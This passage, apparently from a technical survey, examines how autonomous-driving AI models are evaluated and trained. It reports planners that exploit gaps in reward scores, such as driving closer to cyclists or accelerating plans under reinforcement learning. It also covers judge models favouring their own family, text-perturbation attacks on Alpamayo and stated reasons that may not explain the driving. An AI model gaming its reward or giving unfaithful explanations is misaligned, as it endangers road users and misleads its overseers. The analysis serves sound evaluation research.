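Others use reinforcement learning. The planner proposes several paths for one scene, a program computes the PDMS of each, and training makes the above-average paths more likely. If four paths score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0, the average is 0.675, so training makes the first three more likely and the last less likely. If all four leave the road, all score zero, so none is above average and the planner learns nothing from the scene. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this problem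 for EPDMS.

In *ExploreVLA* (Sheng et al., 2026), the method raised the planner's PDMS from 88.5 to 90.2, and the planner also stayed on the road more often. But a planner can score higher while becoming more dangerous. Suppose a planner passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, makes 85% of the possible progress and meets every other check. It scores (5 + 2 + 4.25)/12 = 0.94. After training, it slows down less and leaves only 0.3 metres, so a slight wobble by the cyclist would cause a crash. But it hits nothing, and it would still hit nothing if it held its speed and heading, so it loses no points for safety. Its progress rises to 95%, which raises its score to (5 + 2 + 4.75)/12 = 0.98.

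PDMS does not check whether a car is driving on the wrong side of the road. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this omission by shifting paths sideways so that the car travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic. The average PDMS for these paths differed by only 0.00002 from the average for 42 matching paths in the correct lane.

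They also compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning. Training the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive on PDMS raised its PDMS score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its lane keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. Its score on EPDMS, which counts both, still rose by 0.02. NoRD, which started from a much lower score, improved on nearly every measure. Behaviour that a score doesn't count can therefore get worse when a planner is trained on that score, but it doesn't always.

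### AlpaGym

NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* is free software for reinforcement learning in the AlpaSim simulator. The model drives a scene, a program scores the whole drive, and training adjusts the model. NVIDIA suggests a simple reward to start with:

reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

If progress runs from 0 to 1, then under these weights a manoeuvre that adds 0.2 to progress raises the expected reward as long as it increases the chance of a collision by less than 2 percentage points. No sensible driver would accept that risk to get a little further along a 20-second route. The weights are a starting point rather than a standard for safe driving, since NVIDIA advises developers to add terms for the failures they see.

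The reward has no term for traffic lights, so a car that crosses on red without hitting anything loses at most a little reward for departing from the recorded path. *AXE* (2026), a report on a planner trained in AlpaSim for NVIDIA's competition, acknowledges a similar gap. The planner's training labels don't include the state of traffic lights, so it can run a red light.

NVIDIA recommends testing the trained model on AlpaSim scenes held back from training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training scenes, but not whether it has learned to exploit a fault in the simulator, because the held-back scenes run on the same software. For example, a model trained while the competition's off-road check was switched off could have learned to cut across corners by leaving the road, and it would have passed the test on the held-back scenes too.

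### Training on one measure and testing on another

A measure that was not used in training gives a better test. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the Toyota-led team behind the wrong-way experiment adapted a planner to 13 kilometres of city driving. They trained it first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on an extended version of EPDMS. The reinforcement learning raised its score on recorded driving from 0.784 to 0.809. But in a closed-loop test with generated images, its success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1%, and its collision rate rose from 7.8% to 12.2%.

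The test had only 90 events, so the fall in the success rate amounts to about six events, but the team found a likely cause. The first half-second of each plan was about 0.7 m/s faster than the car's current speed. This barely affected the score, which covered the whole four-second plan. When the researchers made the start of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. In the closed-loop test, however, the car followed only the first 0.53 seconds of each plan, then made a new plan from its higher speed. If every plan added 0.7 m/s, seven plans would add 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h.

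The researchers then applied the same scoring rules to the drive that results from repeated replanning, and training on that score gave a success rate of 94.4%. The rules were therefore adequate for these events when applied to what the car would actually do. On NAVSIM data, even the original reward helped slightly, raising the success rate from 88.3% to 89.6%, so the reversal did not occur on every dataset.

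Whether a gain from training holds up can also depend on the controller. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen-Drive, a vision-language driving model, through 288 closed-loop scenes under two set-ups. When a simulated controller and vehicle followed the plans, reinforcement learning cut the number of drives that left the road from 66 to 27. When the simulator placed the car exactly where each plan said, reinforcement learning raised it from 26 to 111. In an earlier run of the second set-up, most plans showed the car slowing down, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed for a given moment than the previous plan had, which repeatedly delayed the braking.

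Real cars have controllers and inertia, so the first set-up is closer to real driving. The result shows that a gain measured with one controller may not hold with another, though it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made Qwen-Drive worse on the road.

Some gains do carry over to other tests. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut the model's off-road rate in AlpaSim from 24% to 12%, although the model made less progress and had slightly more close encounters. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a model to predict PDMS and used its predictions as the reward for a driving model, whose Driving Score on Bench2Drive rose from 40.2 to 51.4. Collision results are less encouraging. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) used a learned score to choose among eight plans from Alpamayo 1.5. The average AlpaSim score improved and the car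 left the road less often, but collisions increased slightly.

### One base model for the driver, simulator and critic

Waymo says its driver, simulator and critic are "fueled by the same underlying AI", which is its foundation model. The critic analyses drives, flags bad ones and rates their quality. Waymo says that without a discerning critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". Waymo adapts the foundation model separately to each role and then distils each version into a smaller model.

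Waymo uses the critic in both training and testing. In simulation, it helps to reward or penalise the driver. It also flags poor driving on the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the driver to learn from and uses the critic to check in simulation whether the problem has gone. If the critic wrongly rates a behaviour as good, training can make that behaviour more common, and the same critic may rate it as good again in testing.

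A similar arrangement is possible with Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA offers for teaching smaller driving models, labelling their training data and evaluating their output. If a developer used it for all three, the evaluation could miss mistakes that the smaller model had learned from Alpamayo.

The argument for concern has several steps:

1. The driver, simulator and critic inherit much of what they know from one base model and its training data.
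2. The base model represents some things badly because its data rarely contain them or label them wrongly.
3. Adapting the model to each role does not fully correct these weaknesses.
4. A simulated test reveals a fault only if the simulator produces the dangerous scene and the critic recognises the bad driving.
5. Therefore, the test misses faults that come from a shared weakness more often than the critic's overall accuracy suggests.

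Suppose the driver, simulator and critic share a base model that has never learned to represent a tow strap stretched between two vehicles. The driver detects a gap and plans a path through it. The simulator generates the two vehicles without the strap, so the simulated car passes safely. If the car heads for such a gap on a real drive and brakes hard to stop late, the critic detects no reason for the stop and gives the driver a lower score for it. Running more simulations would not expose the problem, because none would contain a strap.

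Waymo's description supports the claim of a common base, and few engineers would dispute that learned models have blind spots, so the argument depends on the third step. If separate training removes most of the common weaknesses, the driver's and critic's errors may be nearly independent. Waymo doesn't report in either of its two accounts how often the driver and critic fail in the same scenes, so outsiders can't tell whether they are.

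### How Waymo's safeguards answer the concern

Waymo describes several safeguards that could reduce the overlap or catch what it hides.

| Safeguard | What Waymo says publicly | What its two accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | Each role has its own adapted and distilled model | How far their errors still overlap |
| Structured outputs | The base model also produces objects, their attributes and a road layout, which support checks and feedback | Which rules check them, and how often an object is missing |
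| Human review | Engineers study the most complex cases, and experts contribute to release decisions | Whether people also review drives that the critic did not flag |
| Road outcomes | Waymo uses driverless miles and feedback from riders to find problems, and publishes safety data | How well the critic's ratings predict crashes |
| Validation layer | A separate AI-based system checks every proposed path on board | Whether it shares the base model or its training data |

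Training the driver and critic separately may help more than one would expect given their common base, because the critic's task is easier. The driver has a fraction of a second to respond, while a critic reviewing a recording can take longer and use what happened next. If the car hits the strap, even a critic that cannot recognise straps can detect the sudden stop.

Structured outputs work best for faults that a program can measure. If the list of objects includes a cyclist, a fixed rule can calculate that the car passed 0.3 metres away, however the critic rates the manoeuvre. The rule cannot measure the distance to a strap that is missing from the list, and the validation layer has the same limit if it relies on that list.

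Human reviewers can find the critic's misses only if they look at drives it passed. If they checked 3,000 randomly chosen passed drives and found no serious fault, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 passed drives contained a serious fault that people can recognise.

Road outcomes are the most independent check, since a collision happens whether or not any model interprets the scene correctly, but they are available only after the car is on the road.

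### Language models as graders

Researchers also use language models to grade driving models' written answers and explanations, because human grading is slow and expensive. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini receives a question, a human-written chain of reasoning with the correct answer, and the driving model's response. It gives the response a mark from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria, such as common sense and obeying traffic rules, and the overall score is the average of these marks. With five criteria, an answer that recommended highly unsafe driving could get 1 for traffic rules and 9 for each of the other four, and still score 7.4 overall.

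Graders agree with people best when the question is narrow and the graders have a correct answer to compare with. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) asked graders whether a response identified the same hazard as the reference answer, including its cause and timing. On 100 responses, DeepSeek-V3 matched human verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If half the responses were correct, a kappa of 0.96 would mean the grader and humans agreed on 98 of the 100.

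Agreement is lower for marks on a scale. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) compared GLM-4.7's marks for "what if" reasoning with marks from three experts who had not seen the model's. The correlation was 0.80, and the marks differed by an average of 1.22 points out of 10. A model grader like this can compare averages over many answers, but it can't reliably tell a 6 from a 7. Model graders may also miss gaps in an explanation. *C2-Faith* (2026), which is not specific to driving, found that they overestimate how complete a chain of reasoning is when steps are missing.

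Judging the driving itself is harder. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired human drivers' paths with alternatives from a library, in scenes where EPDMS seemed likely to score the human driver wrongly, and trained a vision-language model to pick the path that people prefer. In *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the model instead decides which of seven rules apply to the scene, and ordinary programs calculate the results. If the car moves around roadworks, for instance, the model can leave out the lane-keeping rule. *DriveJudge* compared these judges and others on 862 of the *DriveCritic* pairs.

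| Judge | Choices that match the human label |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, without special training | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1, without special training | 55.5% |
| EPDMS | 56.5% |
| Displacement error | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | 82.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two general-purpose models were barely useful. EPDMS did little better, but the researchers had picked scenes where it is weak. Displacement error is measured from the human driver's path, so that path always scores best. The metric's 70.5% is therefore the share of pairs in which the human's path was labelled as better, and DriveCritic is only six points more accurate than always choosing that path.

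The labels are open to question. Song and colleagues say that one person, the paper's main author, labelled the whole test set, but Sun and colleagues describe the labels as GPT-4's, with human checks. If a language model produced the first version, its output may have influenced the standard used to judge other language models. Clear instructions also matter, since Song and colleagues report that GPT-5, when given guidance taken from the annotator's rules, reached 82% accuracy on the pairs that differ mainly in progress.

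A model used as a judge may also favour models from its own family. *Robusto-2* (2026) used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family to rate how closely driving models' answers agreed with people's. The average agreement was 0.218, but it fell to −0.004 when the two driving models from the same family were excluded. *Robusto-2* attributes most of the apparent agreement to this shared family. The two models may also have answered more like people than the others did, and a judge from another family could test this.

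These relationships are easy to overlook because the models have different names. One of the two models, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, is based on Qwen. Alpamayo 1.5 appears to build on Cosmos-Reason2, since its software needs that model to prepare its inputs. DriveJudge is also a fine-tuned Qwen model, so a developer who used it to grade Alpamayo 1.5 would probably be using a judge related to the driver.

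## Whether the model uses what it sees and withstands changed inputs

A driving model with visual grounding acts on what is in its camera images, and a robust one isn't disrupted by irrelevant changes such as light fog. A test of one property can mislead about the other. For example, a model that ignores its cameras can pass a fog test because fog doesn't affect its driving, even though it has no visual grounding.

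Suppose an engineer takes 100 scenes with a pedestrian on a crossing and makes two edited copies of each, one with light fog added, which should not change the model's driving plan, and one with the pedestrian removed, which should. A model that always brakes, regardless of what the images contain, passes every fog test and fails every removal test.

The blind network tested on NAVSIM receives no images, so fog would not lower its score. A small drop in score on damaged images is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model has been shown to use the images.

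### DriveBench

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench to test whether vision-language models use the images when they answer driving questions. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and two models made for driving, in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of image corruption and no visual information. The corruptions included darkness, snow, water on the lens, a failed camera, motion blur and compression errors.

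The benchmark's 19,200 images and 20,498 questions all come from 200 moments of driving. Only 1,261 questions are about undamaged images. Most of the rest repeat those questions with damaged images or ask about the damage, so the totals overstate how varied the sample is.

Damaging the images barely changed most models' scores. GPT-4o's answers about planning scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images, 75.4 on average with damaged ones and 73.2 with black ones. People's accuracy fell markedly on the damaged images, so the damage hid useful information.

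Multiple-choice questions about how a nearby object is moving are a clearer test, because a well-written explanation doesn't raise the score. Guessing among the three options would score about 33%, and people scored 93.3% on clean images.

| Model | Correct with clean images | Correct with black images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
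| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The accuracy of GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL differed by one point with clean images and by 36 points with black ones, so accuracy on clean images didn't show which model was using them. Three of the seven models clearly depended on the images, while the other four did about as well without them.

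They could do this because each question contains clues: it names a camera and gives the object's position in the image. A vehicle near the middle of the front camera's view, for example, is probably going straight ahead. Xie and colleagues mapped the answers that the smaller Qwen2-VL gave when shown black images, and found that it could guess from these positions.

A second set of questions covered what the ego vehicle would do next. With clean images, the models scored between 23% and 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing the images could hardly lower these scores, so this set provides little evidence of whether the models' answers are grounded in them.

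### How data and metrics hid the problem

DriveBench draws on an older dataset, DriveLM, in which "going straight" is the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the ego vehicle's behaviour. A program that always gives that answer gets the same score without any images. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, which removed this shortcut but left the position clues in place.

Common language metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. If the reference is "the car ahead is braking, so slow down", the answer "the car ahead is turning, so slow down" matches seven of the eight words but misstates what the car is doing. The DriveLM model, trained on this dataset, scored higher than the others on ROUGE-L but lower than GPT-4o when a language model graded the content. Xie and colleagues conclude that its training had mainly taught it the format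 of the answers.

Grading with language models has its own problems. In one example, the same answer scored 86 when the grader had only the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well. In another, GPT-4o received a motion-blurred image and answered that the ego vehicle was driving fast. This matched the reference answer and scored 100, but Xie and colleagues think GPT-4o inferred the speed from the artificial blur.

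The models could often recognise image damage but rarely mentioned it unprompted. When the question referred to the damage, most models' accuracy fell, partly because they began to answer that the image didn't allow a conclusion. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points. Plain accuracy scoring penalises such answers, although they would be preferable in a car.

### Newer models

Newer models can be much better at declining to answer without a picture. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (November 2026) removed the images from 2,991 answerable questions, and Google's Gemma 4 abstained on 2,884 of them. However, abstaining was one of the permitted answers, so some of the improvement may come from the test's format.

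Acting on what is in the picture remains harder. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) showed six recent general-purpose models a simulated road from above and mirrored the image left to right. A model that had chosen to steer left should then choose right, but the best model made the correct swap only 13.4% of the time. Two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, were fairly good at judging whether the vehicle ahead was close, so they used some of the image but not the part needed for steering.

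The same study shows why such tests need a control. One model changed its answer in 79% of cases when it received the identical image twice. The fact that it also changed its answer in 77% of cases when a blank image replaced the real one is therefore not evidence that it depends on the image.

Driving models vary widely in how well they withstand degraded images. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on NAVSIM with blurred, darkened, noisy and heavily compressed images. Halving the brightness lowered AutoVLA's PDMS from 89.5 to 80.4 but ReCogDrive-8B's only from 90.9 to 90.4. Simulated snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models, so the ranking on clean images is a poor guide to the ranking in bad weather.

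Training on blurred and darkened images cut one model's average score drop on such images from 2.2 points to 0.4, without lowering its score on clean ones. The training also helped with motion blur, but hardly at all with noise or compression. Fu and colleagues also tested an imitation-trained version of NoRD, which lost an average of 0.3 points to motion blur, compression and noise, less than any other released driving VLA in the comparison, but it also had the lowest clean score, 76.6.

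### A driving model without its camera

Most of these tests score either the model's answers to questions or a single plan. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (May 2026) altered the images and also measured the driving. They tested only one model, the three-billion-parameter Impromptu-VLA, which receives one front camera image and a text description of the car's motion over the past three seconds.

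The team removed the image, replaced it with noise, reduced its detail, or scrambled the arrangement of its parts inside the network. They measured the planned path's displacement error on nuScenes and a safety score in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that stages likely collisions. Some of their results are below.

| Change to the visual input | Displacement error | Safety score (higher is safer) | Scenarios with a collision |
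|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.56 | 76.6% |
| Random noise instead of the image | 0.323 m | 1.47 | 73.7% |
| Image removed | 0.333 m | 1.33 | 79.3% |
| Image size cut by 90%, then enlarged again | 0.319 m | 1.07 | 85.0% |
| Large blocks of the image shuffled | 0.325 m | 1.68 | 73.1% |

Removing the image raised the displacement error by 7.1%, or 2.2 centimetres. The planned paths moved by at least 2.2 centimetres on average, and may have moved further, since a path can shift without changing its displacement error.

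The camera mattered more in closed loop, where the safety score fell by 14.6% without the image. In one scenario with a stationary car ahead, the model slowed down with the image and drove on without it.

But Impromptu-VLA crashed in more than three-quarters of the scenarios even with perfect images, so the changes had little room to make its driving worse. A coarse image did more harm than no image, and shuffling large blocks of the image improved the score by 8%. He et al. suggest that the shuffled image led to more cautious driving. If so, the score partly measures caution, so a change in it doesn't measure grounding alone. The experiment needs to be repeated on a model that usually avoids the collision.

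### Errors in the text input

VLAs also take in text, which can contain errors. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) added small surface errors to the text given to Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, like those a faulty speech-to-text system might introduce, and left the images unchanged. The meaning of the text stayed the same, so a robust model should have driven the same way.

An attack on the stated reason counted as successful if a language model judged that the reason had changed by more than a set amount, for example by naming a different object or action. On recorded driving, an attack on the path succeeded if it raised the displacement error by more than one metre. In closed loop, it succeeded if the car's extra distance from the reference path averaged more than a set threshold over several consecutive steps.

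| Test | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving, any of up to 100 tries: reason | 76–89% | 42–63% |
| Recorded driving, any of up to 100 tries: path | 34% | 12% |
| Closed loop, one random error pattern per step: reason | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Closed loop, one random error pattern per step: path | 72% | 48% |

The 89% figure comes from recorded driving, although the paper's summary places it next to the phrase "in closed-loop simulation". It counts a scene as a success if any of up to 100 attempts worked. With 100 attempts, even an error pattern that worked 2.2% of the time would succeed in 89% of scenes (1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰ = 0.89). The real attacks were stronger, needing about seven tries on average when they succeeded. The closed-loop figures are more relevant to driving, but they come from only 50 clips.

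A successful attack also does not always cause a crash. On recorded driving, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1's stated reasons left its collision rate about the same or slightly lower, while successful attacks on its planned path raised the rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6%. In closed-loop tests, the errors added three or four collisions. Changes in the stated reasons were only weakly correlated with changes in the path.

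Some of the successes may be due to chance, because the model's outputs vary from run to run. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation in a clean run from the deviation in the corrupted run, which removes drift common to both but not random differences between them. Comparing two clean runs in the same way would show how many "successes" occur without errors in the text.

The test's realism is also debatable. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Alpamayo 1's standard text as a fixed instruction that the software supplies, so speech recognition is involved only if a developer adds it. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, where speech-recognition errors are more plausible, and corrupting those commands had similar effects. A simple program that tidies the text before the model receives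 it cut the attack's overall success rate against Alpamayo 1's reasons from 84% to 43%.

### Wider tests of trustworthiness

AutoTrust, from December 2024, was an early attempt to test the general trustworthiness of driving VLMs. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists its five categories as trustfulness, safety, robustness, privacy and fairness. Privacy and fairness matter in a product that talks to passengers, but a good result on them doesn't show whether the car will brake in time.

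*Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents SCD-Bench, which tests models' judgement with 5,043 questions about 824 images. Some questions give an ambiguous or contradictory command, such as to follow "the bus" when there are two. Others ask for dangerous driving, describe things that aren't there, or pose ethical dilemmas.

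Outside the dilemmas, GPT-4o classes each response as safe, weakly safe or unsafe. The safety rate is the share of safe responses, and the attack success rate is the share of unsafe ones. GPT-4o had an average safety rate of 83%, against 54% for the best open model and almost zero for the smallest ones. It was grading its own responses, but its classifications matched those of human engineers in 99.74% of cases. Even GPT-4o asked for clarification of unclear references only 42% of the time.

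The safety rate does not measure whether a model follows reasonable commands. Every command in these tasks is one that the model should question or reject, so a model that objected to everything would score close to 100%, even though it would be useless in a car. Similarly, Alpamayo 1 largely ignored clearly written malicious instructions in Teymoorianfard and colleagues' tests, but this could be because it has good judgement or because it takes little notice of instructions in general.

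For its dilemmas, SCD-Bench gives higher scores for consistent choices. Phi-3.5 got the maximum score by choosing the selfish option every time. Options A, B and C stand for egoism, altruism and utilitarianism. If they always appear in that order, a model that answered "A" to every dilemma would also get the maximum score.

*BD-HazardVLM*, from October 2026, tested three open models on roads that are rare in the usual datasets. Its 500 images from Bangladesh include rickshaws, informal crossings, roadside markets and flooded streets. The models had to detect whether there was a hazard, identify it, rate its severity and describe what a careful driver should do.

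The models detected hazards with 88.0% to 89.2% accuracy, but always answering "yes" would have scored 89.0%, because that share of the images contains a hazard. The best model identified the main type of hazard in 38.2% of images, less than the 41% it would have scored by always answering "rickshaw or easybike". InternVL3 rated severity most accurately, at 61.2%, but recognised none of the 58 most serious cases.

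These models couldn't assess hazards reliably on these roads. It is less clear whether the location was the reason, because the benchmark has no matching scenes from elsewhere. Some labels are also subjective, and Al Maruf and colleagues did not have several people label each image independently.

### Does a good answer mean good driving?

The simulated driving tests by de Curtò and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Six recent models each judged whether the vehicle ahead was close and also drove 12 short episodes. The accuracy below gives equal weight to close and distant vehicles, so guessing would score about 50%.

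| Model | Accuracy on closeness | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 87% | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma 4 | 86% | 8 of 12 |
| MiniCPM-V | 64% | 1 of 12 |
| Ministral 3 | 53% | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50% | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45% | 1 of 12 |

Accuracy had no visible relation to crashes. Qwen3.5 chose to slow down in 308 of 310 decisions, which rarely leads to a crash in this simulator, whether or not the model detects anything. In a separate run, a program that always chose "slow" crashed in 3% of episodes. A scripted controller given exact positions crashed in 37.5%, though de Curtò and colleagues call it a weak reference.

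A question-and-answer score is informative when the driving system uses the answers. If a VLM's job is to warn the planner about burning vehicles, its miss rate limits how often the planner gets the warning, so wrong answers reveal a weakness in the system. A high score still doesn't show that the planner will act on the warnings it gets.

### Response time

A correct plan can still arrive too late. The relevant response time runs from the moment the camera captures an image to the moment the resulting command takes effect. Given a deadline for this, the usual measure is

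miss rate = control steps that exceed the deadline / all control steps

An average can hide these misses. A system that takes 0.1 seconds in 95% of steps and 2 seconds in the rest averages about 0.2 seconds, but misses a half-second deadline in 5% of steps.

Jeon and colleagues timed Alpamayo 1 on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop computer. The model took about 4 seconds to produce one trajectory, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres. Writing the reason took up a large part of that time, since the model produced about ten tokens a second and a typical reason had 11 to 20 tokens. Refining the path took about 0.65 seconds, and processing the images and other input took most of the remaining time.

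The model took 13.33 seconds to generate six trajectories because it wrote a separate reason for each. Jeon and colleagues made all six share one reason and removed wasted memory operations, which cut the time to 4.10 seconds with little change in driving quality. The model is still far too slow for direct control, though they note that such models often run alongside a faster network. These figures don't apply to NVIDIA's smaller in-car model, which is much faster.

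Changed inputs can also slow a model's response by lengthening its reasoning. In *ReasonBreak*, text errors at least doubled the length of Alpamayo 1's reason in 25% of scenes, again counting the most effective of up to 100 tries. At ten tokens a second, doubling a 15-token reason adds 1.5 seconds.

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) points out that tests on recorded driving don't penalize delay. To address this, *SlackDrive* (2026) proposes a version of EPDMS that accounts for timeliness. Closed-loop tests can include the delay directly. In *SWIFT* (2026), a planner tested on Bench2Drive had a Driving Score of 50.2 when its commands took effect half a second late and 11.3 when they took effect one second late.

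A model's computation time understates the real delay. In a field test reported in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model met a 1.2-second deadline when the vehicle was parked and only computation time was counted. When the vehicle was moving, 20% of control steps missed the deadline. The current plan was typically based on an image 2.26 seconds old, because each plan stays in use until the next one arrives. At 20 km/h, a car travels about 13 metres in that time.

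General-purpose models are even slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four of them drove a real Toyota Corolla and typically took 4.9 to 22.2 seconds to issue a command.

Researchers have not agreed on how quickly a driving system must respond. Hu and colleagues say that systems must respond in under 50 milliseconds and do not yet do so, while *SWIFT* puts the requirement at around 100. But its experiment tested only delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, so the limit could lie well above 100. The limit also depends on speed, because in 100 milliseconds a car travels 1.4 metres at 50 km/h and 3.3 metres at 120 km/h.

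### Knowing when it doesn't know

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses three measures to test different aspects of calibration.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

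ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group's accuracy is 75%, 15 points below its confidence, while the second group's accuracy is 60%, which matches its confidence. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

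The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is 0.222, and lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

A second model gives the same 100 answers, 69 of them right, but assigns 69% confidence to every one. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.214, both better than the first model's. Because its confidence never varies, it can't help decide when to slow down or call for help, and only the AUROC of 0.5 shows this.

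Averages also hide failures in unfamiliar conditions. If 2% of the test images show fog, and the model is 90% confident but 50% accurate on them, those images add only 0.008 to the ECE. Developers need to measure calibration separately in unfamiliar conditions where the model is likely to perform poorly.

Confidence is useful if the system acts on it. De Curtò and colleagues combined Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 into a hazard detector in which each model votes twice, once on the original image and once on its mirror image. The detector's accuracy, weighted equally between hazards and clear roads, was 95.4%. When it handed images with tied votes to a conventional controller, accuracy on the remaining 82% rose to 97.3%.

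*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further by guaranteeing a limit on how often a safety monitor misses unsafe paths. A VLM receives the front camera image with the planned path and rates how dangerous the path is. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold for raising an alarm. In the simplest version, engineers collect 99 paths known to be unsafe, have the VLM rate them, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest danger rating. Any path rated at or above that threshold raises an alarm. The chance of missing a new unsafe path is then at most 5 in 100, however poor the VLM is, although a poor one will raise many false alarms.

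The guarantee holds only if the new path comes from the same kind of driving as the 99 calibration paths. The paper's method adjusts its calibration to the type of scene, which helps when conditions vary in ways the engineers have labelled. The 5% figure no longer applies to a scene if the calibration data included no scenes of that kind.

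## Whether the model's stated reasons explain its driving

Some driving models write a reason for each path, such as "slow down because the light is red". Passengers and crash investigators may assume that this reason explains what the car did. A written reason can have four properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | How to test it |
|---|---|
| It is plausible | Ask people whether a sensible driver might give it |
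| It matches the scene | Compare it with the images or with labels |
| It matches the action | Compare the manoeuvre it names with the planned path |
| It helped cause the action | Change the reason, or the object it names, and see whether the path changes |

A model's stated reason can be plausible, true of the scene and consistent with the planned path, yet have no effect on that path. Suppose a car is already braking gently as it nears a red light. The model outputs "slow down because the light is red" and a path that slows the car. But it produced that path by extending the car's recent braking, and would have produced the same one for a green light. At the next junction, the light turns red while the car is moving at a steady speed. The model outputs the same sentence, but its path runs through the red light because it again extends the car's recent motion.

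A faithful explanation has to reflect what produced the action, but its text doesn't have to influence the driving. If the network detects a red light and uses it both to write the explanation and to plan the stop, the explanation is true, even though the car would still stop without it. Testers can check whether the text affects the planned path by editing the text, and whether the object it names does by editing the image.

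### Rewarding good reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* measures the quality of the driving model's stated reason and its consistency with the path. For quality, a large reasoning model compares the reason with a reference and scores it from 0 (unrelated or opposite) to 5 (the behaviour and its causes fully agree). For consistency, a program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with the behaviour the text describes. The consistency score is 1 if both speed and steering agree, and 0 if either disagrees or the program can't interpret the text.

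NVIDIA used both scores as rewards in reinforcement learning on a small version of the model.

| Training | Quality (0–5) | Consistency | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Adding a reward for quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Adding rewards for quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only the quality of the model's reasons improved them but made them match its path less closely. Rewarding both quality and the match raised quality by 45% and also improved the match. NVIDIA measured these gains with the same critic and matching rule that supplied the rewards, so part of the gains may come from the model learning to score well on that critic and rule.

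Neither score tests whether the stated reasons cause the driving. A network could score perfectly on both by first selecting a manoeuvre internally and then generating a sentence and a path that fit it.

### Planning without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether written reasoning improves planning. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 moments from nuPlan's recorded drives. For each moment, GPT-4.1 received labels for the scene and the path the human driver then took, and wrote reasoning to explain that path. They then trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model with different inputs or outputs removed.

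| Version | Score on recorded driving | Score in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
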